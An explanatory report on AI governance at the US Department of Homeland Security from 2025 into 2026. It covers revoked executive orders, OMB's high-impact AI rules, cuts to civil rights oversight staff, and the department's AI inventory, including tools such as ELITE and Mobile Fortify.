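# AI policy at the US Department of Homeland Security since January 2025

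## January to March 2025: what was revoked and what survived

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) is responsible for border protection, immigration control, counterterrorism, disaster management and much of the government's civilian cybersecurity. It was created after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and has about 240,000 employees, according to *Denouncing into the void*, a March 2026 report by the human rights group WOLA. Component agencies do much of its work, including ICE (immigration enforcement), CBP (border protection), TSA (transport security) and CISA, which helps defend civilian government networks and critical infrastructure.

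DHS listed 158 active AI uses in its public inventory in December 2024 (DHS, 2024). It is also responsible for protecting power, water, telecommunications and other critical infrastructure from attacks and failures, including those that involve AI.

Donald Trump returned to the presidency on 20 January 2025. Over the next nine weeks, his administration revoked the executive order that had given DHS AI safety and security tasks, abolished the department's AI advisory board, and put on leave nearly everyone in the office that checked AI uses for civil rights problems. The department's AI rulebook, finished five days before the inauguration, stayed in force.

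### What DHS had in place by 19 January 2025

The oldest policy was EO 13960, an executive order on trustworthy AI in government that Trump signed in December 2020, near the end of his first term. It requires agencies to publish an inventory of their non-classified, non-sensitive AI uses. Under President Biden, Secretary Alejandro Mayorkas created an AI task force in April 2023. The task force drafted Policy Statement 139-06, part of the department's first set of rules on AI, whose principles followed Trump's 2020 order, as Nextgov/FCW reported in *DHS creates new chief of AI and unveils safety policies* (2023). When DHS (2023) announced those rules in September 2023, it also named Eric Hysen, the chief information officer, as its first chief AI officer, the official responsible for the department's AI use.

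Biden issued EO 14110, his executive order on AI, on 30 October 2023. It gave DHS work on AI dangers outside the department. The agencies that oversee each infrastructure sector had to send the secretary an assessment of AI risks in that sector within 90 days, and then at least once a year. DHS had 180 days to incorporate the AI Risk Management Framework of NIST, the government's standards institute, into safety guidelines for infrastructure owners and operators. Within the same 180 days, it had to run a pilot project using AI to find and fix vulnerabilities in government software. It also had to evaluate, by the same deadline, how people might misuse AI to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and send the president a report with recommendations on regulating AI models that could be misused in this way.

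The order also required the secretary to set up the AI Safety and Security Board, a panel of experts from companies, universities and government. The board was to advise DHS and infrastructure operators on security, resilience and incident response where infrastructure uses AI.

Most of these deadlines had passed long before Trump took office; the 180-day deadline expired on 27 April 2024. The order still provided for the yearly risk assessments, the Board, and a second stage in which the White House would coordinate steps to make the infrastructure guidelines mandatory. That stage was due within 240 days of DHS completing the guidelines, which falls in the last weeks of Biden's term if DHS finished on time. The revocation therefore probably cancelled few unfinished DHS assignments, but the larger loss was the instruction that might have turned voluntary guidance into regulation.

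Hysen had created the department's AI Corps, a hiring programme for AI specialists, and published an AI roadmap and guidance on commercial generative AI, as Perez reported for the trade outlet MeriTalk. At the end of 2024, DHS introduced an internal chatbot, DHSChat. According to CDO Magazine, it was available to around 19,000 headquarters employees and to pilot users in ten of the department's operating agencies.

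On 15 January 2025, DHS issued Directive 139-08, its internal rules on using and acquiring AI. Randolph Alles, the under secretary for management, signed the directive, which replaced the 2023 policy statement. The rules cover planning, purchase, testing, operation and incident reporting, and they also apply to the department's intelligence elements and national security systems. The chief AI officer leads governance and sets priorities for deployment, while the chief information officer handles data standards and cybersecurity (Edwards, 2025, *DHS Releases Directive on AI Use & Acquisition*). Contract specifications must address testing, risk management and data ownership.

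Earlier policy had dealt only briefly with forbidden uses. According to FedScoop's *New DHS AI directive sets prohibited uses, expands acquisition governance*, the directive bars DHS personnel from:

- relying on AI output as the sole basis for a law enforcement or civil enforcement action, or for denying a government benefit;
- using AI to make or support decisions through unlawful or improper consideration of race, religion, nationality, disability and similar traits, or of emotional state or predicted future behaviour;
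- improperly profiling, targeting or discriminating against people on those same grounds;
- conducting unlawful or improper monitoring, surveillance or tracking that is systemic, indiscriminate or large-scale;
- passing DHS data or AI output to third parties for uses that break the law or government policy;
- using AI in any other way that breaks the law or government policy.

The bans are real limits, but they depend heavily on who interprets their qualifiers and who checks compliance. An officer who weighs an AI match alongside one other piece of evidence has not made it the sole basis for a decision. Mass tracking is banned only where it is "unlawful or improper", and somebody has to decide what is improper. The last two items add little to what law and policy already forbid.

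### Two executive orders in four days

Trump revoked EO 14110, Biden's AI order, on his first day in office through EO 14148, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), which lists it among 78 items. The statement of purpose attacks diversity programmes, border policy and climate policy but does not mention AI. The order also directed two White House policy councils to review agency actions taken under the revoked orders and to rescind, replace or amend them "as appropriate".

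Three days later, the administration gave its reasons concerning AI in EO 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Trump declared it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" and called for AI systems free of "ideological bias or engineered social agendas". Trump's letter to Congress of 17 March 2025 confirms that EO 14148 revoked EO 14110, though people sometimes credit EO 14179 because it mentions revoking AI policies that hold back innovation.

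EO 14179 directed White House advisers to review every policy, directive and regulation that agencies had adopted under EO 14110 and identify those that conflicted with the new policy or stood in its way. None lapsed automatically; agency heads were to suspend, revise or rescind the ones identified, as far as the law allowed. The order also gave OMB, the White House budget office whose memos bind federal agencies, 60 days to revise Biden's two memos on federal AI use and purchasing. OMB issued M-25-21, which replaced the first, on 3 April.

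### The advisory board lost its members, then its existence

DHS ended the AI Safety and Security Board in two separate steps, with different legal effects.

On 20 January, Benjamine Huffman, acting secretary until the Senate confirmed Kristi Noem, sent a memo that immediately ended all current memberships on DHS advisory committees but did not dissolve the committees. TechTarget's *Cyber Safety Review Board axed in DHS cost-cutting move* quotes the stated reason, a commitment to "eliminating the misuse of resources" and to putting national security first. Huffman told outgoing members that they were welcome to reapply. An unnamed senior official said that DHS would no longer tolerate committees pushing agendas that undermined its security mission, the president's agenda or Americans' constitutional rights.

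Gary Peters, the senior Democrat on the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, objected in a letter to Noem on 29 January. Peters accepted that presidents may choose their own advisers, but called removing everyone with no replacements ready "brash and shortsighted". Congress had required some of these committees by law, and one, the Cyber Safety Review Board, was investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking campaign against telecommunications companies. Peters asked Noem to reinstate the members or appoint qualified successors quickly.

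These arguments are good for several of the committees but weaker for the AI board, which appears only in a list at the end of the letter, with EO 14110 as its founding authority. Congress had never required the board, and the order that did had been revoked nine days earlier, so Noem was free to end it.

On 19 February Trump signed EO 14217, which told White House officials to identify unnecessary advisory committees for closure. The secretary cited that order in DHS's *Notice of Termination of Discretionary Federal Advisory Committees* (2025), which abolished the AI Safety and Security Board and seven other bodies with effect from 7 March. The only reason in the notice is that closing them was in the department's best interest. By then, 46 days had passed since Huffman dismissed the Board's members and Trump revoked EO 14110, the order that called for it. The Board outlasted that order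 because EO 14110 had instructed the secretary to create it using a standing power in the Homeland Security Act of 2002. Revoking the order removed the duty to have a board, but the secretary still had to decide under the same Act to end it.

The Data Privacy and Integrity Advisory Committee was also among the eight, so the department gave up its outside advisers on privacy as well as those on AI in infrastructure.

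### Why the directive and the inventory survived

The AI use case inventory rests on EO 13960, which Trump issued in 2020, and never depended on Biden's order. DHS cited EO 13960 as the inventory's basis on its *Artificial Intelligence Use Case Inventory* page (2025), and EO 13960 is not among the 78 items Trump revoked.

The survival of Directive 139-08 needs more explanation, because DHS issued it while EO 14110 was in force. But it is an internal management directive, and it replaced a policy older than EO 14110. DHS noted in December 2024 that its first AI policies came before OMB's memo on AI risk and that it had followed the stricter standard wherever the two differed. Even if White House reviewers had counted the directive as a product of the Biden order, they would have had to single it out, and DHS would then have had to withdraw or rewrite it. Neither seems to have happened in any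 far-reaching way. Wilkinson (2026) found in *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* that DHS's September 2026 revision mostly matched the January 2025 text in scope and content.

### The inspector general's audit

On 30 January 2025, ten days into the new administration, the DHS inspector general released an audit of how far the department had developed AI policies and put them into effect. Trump's appointees thus received an assessment of work done under Biden.

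The auditors credited DHS for the chief AI officer, the task force and the new guidance. They mainly criticized it for adopting an AI strategy in 2020 and never writing a plan to carry it out, as Nextgov/FCW reported in *DHS must do more to appropriately govern AI, watchdog finds* (2025). They also found the inventory unreliable, which is a reason for caution with the figure of 158 active uses. Components had documented 13 AI uses at least a year late, according to Biometric Update's *DHS struggles to implement AI strategy amid federal policy shifts*. DHS had no formal process for checking the data that components sent in, and little evidence to support its view that its AI uses met federal requirements.

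Biometric Update's *DHS's compliance with AI privacy, civil liberties requirements lacking, IG says* details the most important findings, which concerned two internal offices. The Privacy Office had no formal way to identify which programmes needed a privacy compliance review, rank them, or follow the reviews through to completion. An internal check in 2024 found several incomplete reviews, some of them on generative AI tools. The Office for Civil Rights and Civil Liberties, which investigates complaints and advises the department on rights, had not finished drafting its framework for assessing AI risks and had no regular process for overseeing AI systems in use. The auditors attributed much of this to a lack of resources.

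The auditors made 20 recommendations, including that DHS update its strategy, complete a department-wide framework for AI risk, track privacy reviews properly, and ensure that the civil rights office finishes its framework and has enough resources for continuing oversight. DHS agreed to all 20 (ExecutiveGov, *Audit Flags DHS for Insufficient Governance of AI Use*).

### A new technology chief and a civil rights office without staff

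Hysen, who had been both chief information officer and chief AI officer, left with the Biden administration. In March 2025 Antoine McCord took over as chief information officer, with an IT budget of roughly $11 billion. McCord is a former Marine who has worked in the intelligence agencies and the private sector. *DHS taps Antoine McCord for top tech post*, published by Nextgov/FCW, cites one source who said that McCord arrived with affiliates of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the administration's cost-cutting team, and was excited about using AI. Early reports of his appointment don't mention the chief AI officer role. It is unclear what became of the AI Corps after Hysen left.

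The fate of the civil rights office is much better documented. In a 13 March letter posted on the website of the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, lawmakers warned Noem that the staff cuts they had heard about would be "contrary to the law and Congressional intent". Eight days later DHS put nearly all of the office's staff on leave, with separation dates of 23 May, and did the same at two ombudsman offices that handle immigration and detention complaints. Democracy Forward's *RFK v. DHS complaint* (2025) alleges that the staff had orders to stop all work, even the transfer of pending complaints. DHS justified the cuts by saying that such offices "often function as internal adversaries that slow down operations", CBS News reported in *DHS gutting offices that offer civil rights and immigration liaison services*.

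DHS had agreed with its inspector general that the civil rights office needed enough resources to oversee AI. Seven weeks later, the department removed almost everyone who could have done that work.

Three advocacy groups sued on 24 April, arguing that DHS could not shut offices that Congress had created. In a court declaration of 22 May, the department's acting civil rights officer, Troup Hemenway, said his office would stay open with a head, 20 full-time employees and one more to write reports. The office had employed about 140 people, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *CIS Ombudsman, DHS Civil Rights and Civil Liberties, and Immigration Detention Ombudsman* (2025), so its staff would shrink by about 84 percent even if every post were filled. On 23 May DHS announced that it would not abolish the three offices, and Judge Ana Reyes declined to halt the layoffs. The court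 denied a preliminary injunction as moot on 11 July and refused to reconsider on 27 March 2026, according to the plaintiffs' lawyers' timeline in *Challenging the Department of Homeland Security's Abolishment of Three Key Civil Rights*.

Rehiring was slow. In October 2025, DHS spokesperson Tricia McLaughlin said the office was efficiently "performing all legally required functions", according to an NPR report carried by Michigan Public (2025). Former employees told NPR that they used to review immigration policies and programmes for civil rights violations, and it was no longer clear who did. The following month the Guardian counted nine staff and about 550 active investigations. By March 2026 WOLA put the reduction at 80 percent, including contractors, which suggests some recovery, though the two counts may not cover the same people.

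McLaughlin's claim could be narrowly true, since the law may require less than the office used to do. But so small a staff seems unlikely to be able to both work through the complaints and provide the continuing oversight of AI that the auditors had found missing when the office was at full strength.

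## April 2025 to January 2026: new federal rules and the department's priorities under Noem

On 3 April 2025, thirteen days after DHS put its civil rights staff on leave, OMB issued the two memos that Trump had called for in EO 14179. M-25-21 covers how federal agencies use AI, and M-25-22 covers how they buy it. In the White House (2025) announcement, Greg Barbaccia of the Office of the Federal Chief Information Officer said agencies were falling behind in adopting AI, "largely due to unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes".

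The memos changed Biden's policy less than that complaint suggests. OMB told agencies to move faster and removed some protections, but it kept most of the Biden-era system for AI that affects people's rights or safety. That system matters a great deal at DHS, which uses AI in policing, border control and immigration.

### What M-25-21 kept and dropped

M-25-21 replaced M-24-10, the Biden administration's March 2024 memo. OMB merged the earlier memo's separate categories for AI affecting rights and AI affecting safety into one, high-impact AI. Agencies must still appoint a chief AI officer, run a governance board, publish an inventory of their AI uses, assess the effects of high-impact AI before deploying it, and stop using it if they cannot make it comply with the memo's requirements.

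Waivers date to the March 2024 memo, according to FedScoop's *Here's how federal agencies say they're tackling AI use under Trump*, although an article in the National Law Review lists them among the main differences between the memos. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, also finds similar elements in the two memos and describes the newer one as more flexible and agency-driven.

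The new rules most clearly weaken protections for the people agencies make decisions about. M-24-10 required agencies to notify individuals when AI led to an adverse decision about them, and to let them opt out in favour of a human where practicable. Agencies also had to identify and reduce algorithmic discrimination. The text of *Memo 25-21* (2025) in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, contains no general duty to notify and mentions opting out only for pilots. Agencies must still assess effects on civil rights and plan against unlawful discrimination. They must also offer human review and a chance to appeal "when appropriate", but people who don't know that AI played a part in a decision will struggle to contest that part.

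OMB also pressed agencies to adopt AI. They must remove "unnecessary and bureaucratic requirements", reuse existing tools, and share custom-built AI code and models across government. DHS can probably withhold much of its code, since OMB exempts code whose release would endanger national security, privacy or an agency's operations.

OMB counted its deadlines in days from 3 April 2025. For a large department such as DHS, they fell on these dates:

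| Deadline | Duty under M-25-21 |
|---|---|
| 2 June 2025 | Retain or name a chief AI officer |
| 2 July 2025 | Convene an AI governance board |
| 30 September 2025 | Publish an AI strategy and a compliance plan |
| 29 December 2025 | Update policies on IT, data, cybersecurity and privacy; write a policy on generative AI |
| 3 April 2026 | Document the minimum risk management practices for high-impact AI |

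Neither memo covers AI that is part of a national security system, and the rules on high-impact AI do not bind elements of the intelligence community, such as the DHS Office of Intelligence and Analysis. Directive 139-08 does apply to AI in those systems and to that office.

### How DHS must classify a use

AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. OMB's full definition also covers effects on access to government services, critical infrastructure and strategic assets. It leaves plenty of room for argument, so OMB lists 15 categories of use that it presumes to be high-impact. Several describe everyday DHS work:

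- In law enforcement, the list includes identifying suspects, assessing the risk that individuals pose, forecasting crime, monitoring social media, matching faces or fingerprints, tracking people's locations, and tracking private vehicles over time in public spaces.
- In immigration, it covers preparing or deciding risk assessments of foreign nationals who seek to enter or stay in the US, including for asylum, detention and travel approval.
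- For biometrics more generally, it covers one-to-many identification in publicly accessible places, which means comparing a person against a whole database rather than a single stored record.
- It also covers translation that directly informs an agency decision, which could include an asylum interview.

A tool then goes through the following steps.

1. Officials check whether the use falls into a listed category. If it does, they must start from the presumption that it is high-impact. A use outside the list can still qualify under the definition.
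2. An "appropriate agency official" may determine that a listed use does not in fact meet the definition. The official must notify the chief AI officer in writing, and the agency must normally publish a summary of the determination and its justification. The chief AI officer can overrule it at any time.
3. If the use remains high-impact, the agency must follow the minimum risk management practices or get a waiver from one or more of them. OPM's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, guidance from the government's personnel office, sets out the same choice.
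4. The agency had until 3 April 2026 to document that it had put the practices in place. Where a use does not comply and has no waiver or exemption, the agency must "safely discontinue" the AI function.

Much depends on the phrase "a principal basis" in step 2. An AI output can be one of several principal bases, so the test can cover a face match that the "sole basis" ban in Directive 139-08 does not. OMB also says a use can be high-impact whether or not a human oversees the decision, so adding a human reviewer does not by itself rule out that classification.

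An agency can still argue that a tool only produces leads and that officers base their decisions on what they find afterwards. That will sometimes be true, but it is also a convenient argument for almost any investigative tool. The first official to judge it may work for the office that wants to use the tool, because OMB let the agency choose the "appropriate" official and did not require outside approval. The main checks are publication and the chief AI officer's power to overrule.

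### What the minimum practices require

Agencies must follow seven practices. They must test the AI before deployment under conditions that reflect its expected use, and complete an impact assessment. Once it is running, they must monitor its performance and any harm, train its operators, and provide human oversight, with a fail-safe where practicable. They must also offer review and appeals to people affected, and take feedback from users and the public where appropriate.

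The impact assessment is the most demanding of these. It must state the purpose of the AI and its expected benefit compared with existing methods, describe the quality of the data, and examine the effects on privacy and civil rights. It must also cover costs and set a schedule for reassessment. Someone inside the agency who did not help develop the system must review the assessment, and a named official then signs to accept the risk.

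That gives investigators and courts something to examine later and identifies a person who took responsibility. But the reviewer does not have to come from outside the agency or even from its civil rights office, and an official can accept the risk despite the reviewer's objections. OMB also wants agencies to let trained officials accept risk at the "lowest appropriate level", which should speed up decisions but also makes it more likely that the person accepting the risk wants to use the tool.

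### Waivers and pilots

A chief AI officer can waive a practice for a specific AI application if following it would increase risks to safety or rights overall, or would create "an unacceptable impediment ...". The officer must consult other relevant officials and issue a written decision based on a risk assessment of that system in its particular context.

The chief AI officer cannot delegate this decision and must certify each year that every waiver remains valid. The agency must report each grant or revocation to OMB within 30 days, with the justification and evidence. It must also normally publish a summary, or state publicly that it has no active waivers or determinations.

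The second ground is broad, especially for a department that can describe much of its work as critical. Still, a waiver creates a record that names one senior official as responsible for the decision.

A pilot program is exempt from the minimum practices if it is limited in scale and duration, the chief AI officer certifies it, and the agency tracks that certification centrally. The agency must let people who may interact with the AI opt in or out "when possible", with enough notice to decide, and must still apply those practices "where practicable".

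OMB set no maximum length or number of users for pilots. The opt-out also offers little protection in enforcement, since people cannot decline a scan by a camera they do not know about. Agencies can also reclassify a tool as a pilot after deploying it. FedScoop reported that an ICE licence plate reader went from operational use back to a pilot.

### M-25-22: the rules for buying AI

The purchasing memo, OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), applies to contracts from solicitations issued on or after 30 September 2025, and to older contracts when an agency uses an option to renew or extend them after that date. An existing DHS contract could therefore keep its old terms until DHS next used such an option.

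OMB excludes common commercial products in which AI is a minor feature, such as a word processor that corrects spelling. It also excludes AI that a contractor uses when the contract doesn't require it, though agencies must consider whether to make contractors disclose such use.

Vendor lock-in is a main concern. An agency can become dependent on a supplier when moving its data or retraining its staff would cost too much. OMB tells agencies to write protections into their contracts, such as help with the transition to a successor, portable data and models, rights to code produced under the contract, and clear pricing. When an agency decides not to extend a contract, it should immediately start arranging its continued access to data.

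The memo requires contracts to permanently prohibit vendors from using non-public agency data, or the AI's outputs, to train publicly or commercially available AI without the agency's explicit consent. Vendors may collect and keep agency information only when reasonably necessary for the contract. These limits may be the memo's most valuable protection for DHS, which holds fingerprints, asylum claims and travel records. DHS can still consent to its data being used for training.

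The American-made provision is vaguer. OMB says it is US policy to "buy American" and to maximize the use of AI developed and produced in the United States, as far as the law allows. The provision sets no quota and does not explain how to classify a product built on an American model with foreign components. The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs much of the government's central purchasing, used the same words to define American AI systems when it drafted *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). The draft cites M-25-22 but does not help contracting officers decide hard cases.

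M-25-22 also applies the high-impact rules to contracts. Agencies must judge early, as far as practicable, whether a purchase is likely to involve high-impact uses, and contracts must ensure compliance with the minimum practices. When agencies test a product independently, they must use their own data, which the vendor should not be able to see. This makes it harder for a vendor to tune a product to the test. One footnote describes high-impact AI as "the primary basis" for a decision, which is narrower than "a principal basis", but the same footnote defers to the definition in M-25-21.

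Later rules dealt more with how language models behave. In December 2025 OMB issued M-26-04, which tells agencies to require truth-seeking and ideological neutrality from the large language models they buy. GSA followed with a contract clause effective 19 October 2026. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the clause requires contractors to make reasonable efforts to keep models accurate and to report certain harmful changes within seven days, and that it lets the government suspend a model at any time.

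### DHS's strategy and compliance plan

DHS met OMB's September deadline. Its AI strategy and compliance plan are both dated 30 September 2025 in a list kept by the technology reseller Carahsoft, though another Carahsoft list dates the strategy 26 September. The first list includes documents from as late as March 2026 but no newer DHS strategy.

Kiteworks' *DHS AI Strategy Unveiled* describes three main parts of the strategy. DHS would build a shared gateway that gives all its components access to approved AI services, instead of each buying its own. It would set common standards for data quality, better track where data came from, and make sharing between components easier. It would also tie AI spending to measurable results for the department's missions. Kiteworks sells a product that it says already does what DHS wants, so its claim that the strategy "mandates" this architecture warrants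 some skepticism. A law firm's article in the National Law Review, *Federal Agencies Roll Out AI Strategy Plans* (2025), confirms the gateway plan and describes the change to security approvals as a department goal.

That change is called continuous authorization. Federal IT systems need formal approval before they start operating, and agencies have often repeated the review only every few years. Under the new approach, DHS would monitor security continuously and base its approval on the results, which could shorten the wait for new tools and catch some problems sooner. But a security approval covers whether a system is safe to connect and run. A face recognition tool could pass every security check and still misidentify people, so continuous authorization cannot replace an impact assessment.

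Sharing data more easily could save officers from working with outdated or duplicate records, but it also lets one component use information that another collected for a different purpose. How much that matters depends on the privacy reviews, which the inspector general had found DHS was not tracking properly.

The compliance plan confirmed that McCord, the chief information officer, was also chief AI officer, FedScoop reported. McCord could therefore grant waivers, certify pilots and overrule officials who decided that a listed use was not high-impact. Under the plan, the chief AI officer consults other officials, including a senior AI official chosen by the component, before documenting a waiver decision. DHS promised to track waived practices in its AI inventory and reconsider each waiver every year, but it did not say whether it had granted any.

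OMB allows one person to hold both jobs, as Hysen had. Combining them has an advantage, because a chief AI officer without control over IT may find it hard to stop anything. But the same official is also responsible for getting new technology into use, and has to decide when the safeguards impede that work too much.

The governance board could provide a counterweight. OMB requires an official at deputy secretary level to chair it, with the chief AI officer as vice-chair and members who represent privacy, civil rights and civil liberties as well as IT, budget and legal staff. DHS could easily fill the civil rights seat, but given the cuts of March 2025, it is doubtful that its occupant had the staff to examine dozens of systems.

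DHS also reported finishing the AI risk management framework it promised in its 2024 compliance plan. That seems to address at least part of the inspector general's criticism. The department named data governance and IT infrastructure as its main obstacles to using AI, and said it was consolidating IT tools across components.

### Noem's priorities

Noem seems to have said little in public about AI. The strategy is weak evidence of her views, because OMB required one from every large department and supplied the template. Funding is better evidence of the department's priorities, although the White House and Congress shaped it too.

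*DHS Artificial Intelligence Efforts Sustain Momentum and Funding*, an August 2025 GovWin market analysis for government contractors, found that DHS and its components were still paying for AI across a range of missions. Larger sums came from the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, the tax and spending law that Trump signed on 4 July 2025. It gave CBP about $6.2 billion for border technology and screening, and explicitly allowed CBP to buy AI and machine learning, inspection equipment, surveillance technology and a biometric entry and exit system. ICE received nearly $30 billion for enforcement and removals, part of it for information technology.

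The law bars CBP from spending the border technology money on surveillance towers along the southwest and northern borders unless it has tested and accepted them as autonomous. Autonomous towers use AI or similar algorithms to detect and track things without continuous human control.

Budgets suggest that the department's AI priorities under Noem are border surveillance, screening and immigration enforcement. That would fit her wider agenda, but budgets don't show how she weighed the risks.

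Staff use of chatbots received less attention. A 2023 DHS policy had let employees use approved commercial tools after training and with a supervisor's permission, but barred them from entering sensitive information or data about individuals. M-25-21 said that agencies "should" have a generative AI policy by 29 December 2025, with terms for acceptable use and adequate safeguards, whereas it used "must" for most other duties. Meanwhile, FedScoop reported that GSA had made deals with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI to supply agencies with models for $1 or less over the next year, and had launched a service, USAi, where agencies could test them.

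Noem's most distinctive intervention in purchasing was a June 2025 order that contracts and grants above $100,000 come to her for approval. The order was not specific to AI, but it gave her a say over nearly every substantial AI purchase and may have prevented some waste. It also worked against OMB's instructions to cut bottlenecks and have decisions made at the lowest appropriate level. It was a poor safeguard for AI because the threshold was based on cost rather than risk. A cheap tool for deciding whom to investigate might not need the secretary's signature, even though a large order of routine software would.

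## 2026: the public inventory, the April deadline and the revised directive

DHS published its first annual AI inventory under M-25-21 on 28 January 2026. The inventory listed 51 active uses as high-impact, 108 as not high-impact, and another 46 as "presumed high-impact but determined not high-impact", according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026).

News outlets gave different totals for the same inventory. The three ratings add up to 205 active uses. MeriTalk reported the same ratings but counted 209 active uses, so four may have had no rating. Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026) counted 238 uses and described them all as in deployment. DHS has included retired uses in past inventories, which probably explains most of the gap. "Active" uses also include tools that DHS is still developing or testing.

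The number of active uses had grown by nearly 37 percent since July 2025. ICE added 25, nearly doubling its total to 51, and CBP had 83. DHS listed 86 uses for law enforcement, 49 of them at CBP and 29 at ICE, and rated 35 of the 86 as high-impact. Thirty uses across the department involved facial recognition.

Some of this growth may reflect better reporting. The inspector general's 2025 audit found 66 uses that DHS kept on its internal list but left off the public one without formal justification, according to *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (EconoTimes, 2026). A single entry can also cover a whole platform. *ICE plans AI assistant to have role in use case development* (Wilkinson, 2026) describes STELLA, a platform on which ICE developers will build and test tools based on large language models. STELLA has one entry, as an "AI assistant",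 and ICE says it may add more entries once teams start using the platform.

### ELITE and the address argument

ELITE, short for Enhanced Lead Identification and Targeting for Enforcement, is a tool from the data analytics company Palantir that helps ICE officers find people to arrest and deport. It uses generative AI to extract information from records such as rap sheets and warrants.

DHS accepted that ELITE fell into a category that OMB presumes to be high-impact, but determined that ELITE itself did not meet the definition. It argued that the outputs "are limited to normalized address data" (addresses in a standard format) and are not a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect individuals. According to DHS, officers review and validate the leads before deciding what to do.

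The point about addresses is weak because OMB's definition depends on what officials do with an output, regardless of the kind of data. An address matters more in an arrest operation than on a mailing list because it determines which home officers go to. If it is out of date, they may confront whoever lives there now.

The point about officers is stronger, provided that they do check. An officer who compares each address with the original warrant is using the AI mainly to save time. But Biometric Update's *ICE using data and probability to decide where to detain* describes a larger role, in which ICE relies on ELITE's confidence scores to identify targets and direct enforcement. It reports that the tool favours sending officers to a neighbourhood over being certain about one address. If that is right, the output seems to be a principal basis for where ICE operates. DHS may have rated only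 the language model that reads the records, while the scores come from another part of ELITE. That would make the determination easier to defend, but it would leave out the scoring, which matters most.

### Mobile Fortify: high-impact and already in use

ICE officers use Mobile Fortify, a phone app, to identify people in the field. The app sends face images, fingerprints and photos of identity documents to matching systems that CBP runs. The Japanese company NEC supplies the facial recognition technology, as Biometric Update's *ICE facial recognition app Mobile Fortify powered by NEC* reported from the inventory.

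The app clearly meets the high-impact test because face matching by law enforcement is on OMB's list and a match can affect whether officers detain someone. DHS rated the app high-impact at both ICE and CBP.

ICE had been using it since 20 May 2025. Eight months later, the agency was still working on the impact assessment, operator training and monitoring for violations of privacy and civil liberties. ICE had no adequate fail-safe and no way for people to appeal. DHS disclosed that ICE "did not train, test, or evaluate the AI models". CBP may have tested them, but M-25-21 calls for testing under conditions that reflect the expected use, and a photo taken in the street differs a lot from one taken at a border checkpoint.

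ICE had probably not missed OMB's deadline, which was still two months away, but the people it scanned in the meantime went without these safeguards. In a November 2025 letter published by the privacy group EPIC (2025), a coalition accused ICE of treating the app's results as a definitive determination of immigration status. The coalition pointed out that DHS's facial recognition policy forbids using a match as the sole basis for enforcement. If the accusation is correct, finishing the paperwork would not stop officers from breaking the department's own rule.

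By June, DHS was reporting that it had established sufficient monitoring for Mobile Fortify, but EconoTimes found that the department gave no monitoring results or performance rate.

The public knows about these gaps only because DHS rated the app high-impact. If DHS had argued that officers make the final decision, as it did for ELITE, it would have had to disclose far less.

### Does human review settle the matter?

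For most of the 46 uses it ruled out, DHS similarly argued that the technology supports officers but is not the principal basis for their decisions. Emily Froude, a research analyst at the legal group Democracy Forward, disputes this in *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance* (2026). Froude argues that by the time officers see an output, the software has already determined what to include and how to present it. In Froude's view, officers cannot unsee the output, so it affects what they do even when they think they are judging independently.

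Froude's main example is the Autonomous Surveillance Tower, made by the defence company Anduril, which alerts border agents when it detects what is probably a person. DHS says the tower is not high-impact because the AI "merely alerts" agents to things it was trained to detect. Froude replies that agents cannot watch the whole border themselves, so the alerts determine where armed officers go.

Froude goes too far in saying that DHS has declined to rate its immigration enforcement tools as high-impact, since it gave Mobile Fortify, one of those tools, that rating. The argument about influence is also too broad. Any search engine influences its users, and if that were enough to make a tool high-impact, the word "principal" in OMB's definition would exclude almost nothing.

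It is more convincing to argue only that human review is a weak safeguard when officers cannot check an output themselves or would not have acted without it. The tower is a borderline case, because an agent can check whether the image shows a person but might never have looked there without the alert. For ELITE, it would help to know how often officers reject a lead, but EconoTimes found little in the inventory about how well enforcement tools perform.

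Since human oversight alone does not take a use out of OMB's high-impact category, DHS needs to show what its officers actually rely on.

### What changed after the April deadline

DHS did not post an updated inventory until July, three months after OMB's 3 April deadline, in a version dated 12 June. It had filled in most of the missing information on safeguards, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026). It had also changed the entries for several tools:

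| Tool | Change | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Traveler Self-Service Mobile Identity (CBP) | From high-impact to determined not high-impact | No reason; CBP erased the safeguard information |
| Consular Consolidated Database (used by USCIS, the immigration benefits agency) | From high-impact to determined not high-impact | DHS says it works as an advanced search of visa data |
| Answer Engine (TSA) | Raised to high-impact | No reason, but DHS described the safeguards |
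| License Plate Capture and Analysis (ICE) | From operational to pilot | No reason; ICE erased the safeguard information |
| Real-Time Language Translation Services (ICE) | From pre-deployment to deployed | Start date of June 2025 |
| Hurricane Score (ICE) | Retired | First deployed in February 2019 |
| AI-assisted résumé screening (ICE) | Retired | First deployed in January 2026 |
| AskTSA (TSA) | Entry deleted | No reason; deployed since December 2024 |

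DHS could have documented the safeguards in April and published them later, so the delay does not prove that it missed the deadline. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a policy group, asked what had happened with these tools between April and July. DHS did not respond to FedScoop's request for comment.

DHS explained one of the two lowered ratings. It said that the consular database helps officers search visa applicants' records and is not a principal basis for any decision. Outsiders can assess that argument, which is open to dispute because officers use the database's facial recognition to look for fraud. CBP gave no reason for lowering the rating of its traveller identity tool, and it deleted safeguard information that it had already published. Unless CBP published its justification elsewhere, this looks like a breach of M-25-21.

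ICE's licence plate tool had been operational since September 2025, but in January 2026 all its safeguards were still in progress. After 3 April, ICE could finish them, obtain waivers, stop using the tool or run it as a pilot. Running it as a pilot probably required the least work, because OMB exempted small, temporary pilots. ICE may actually have scaled the tool back, but it did not say so.

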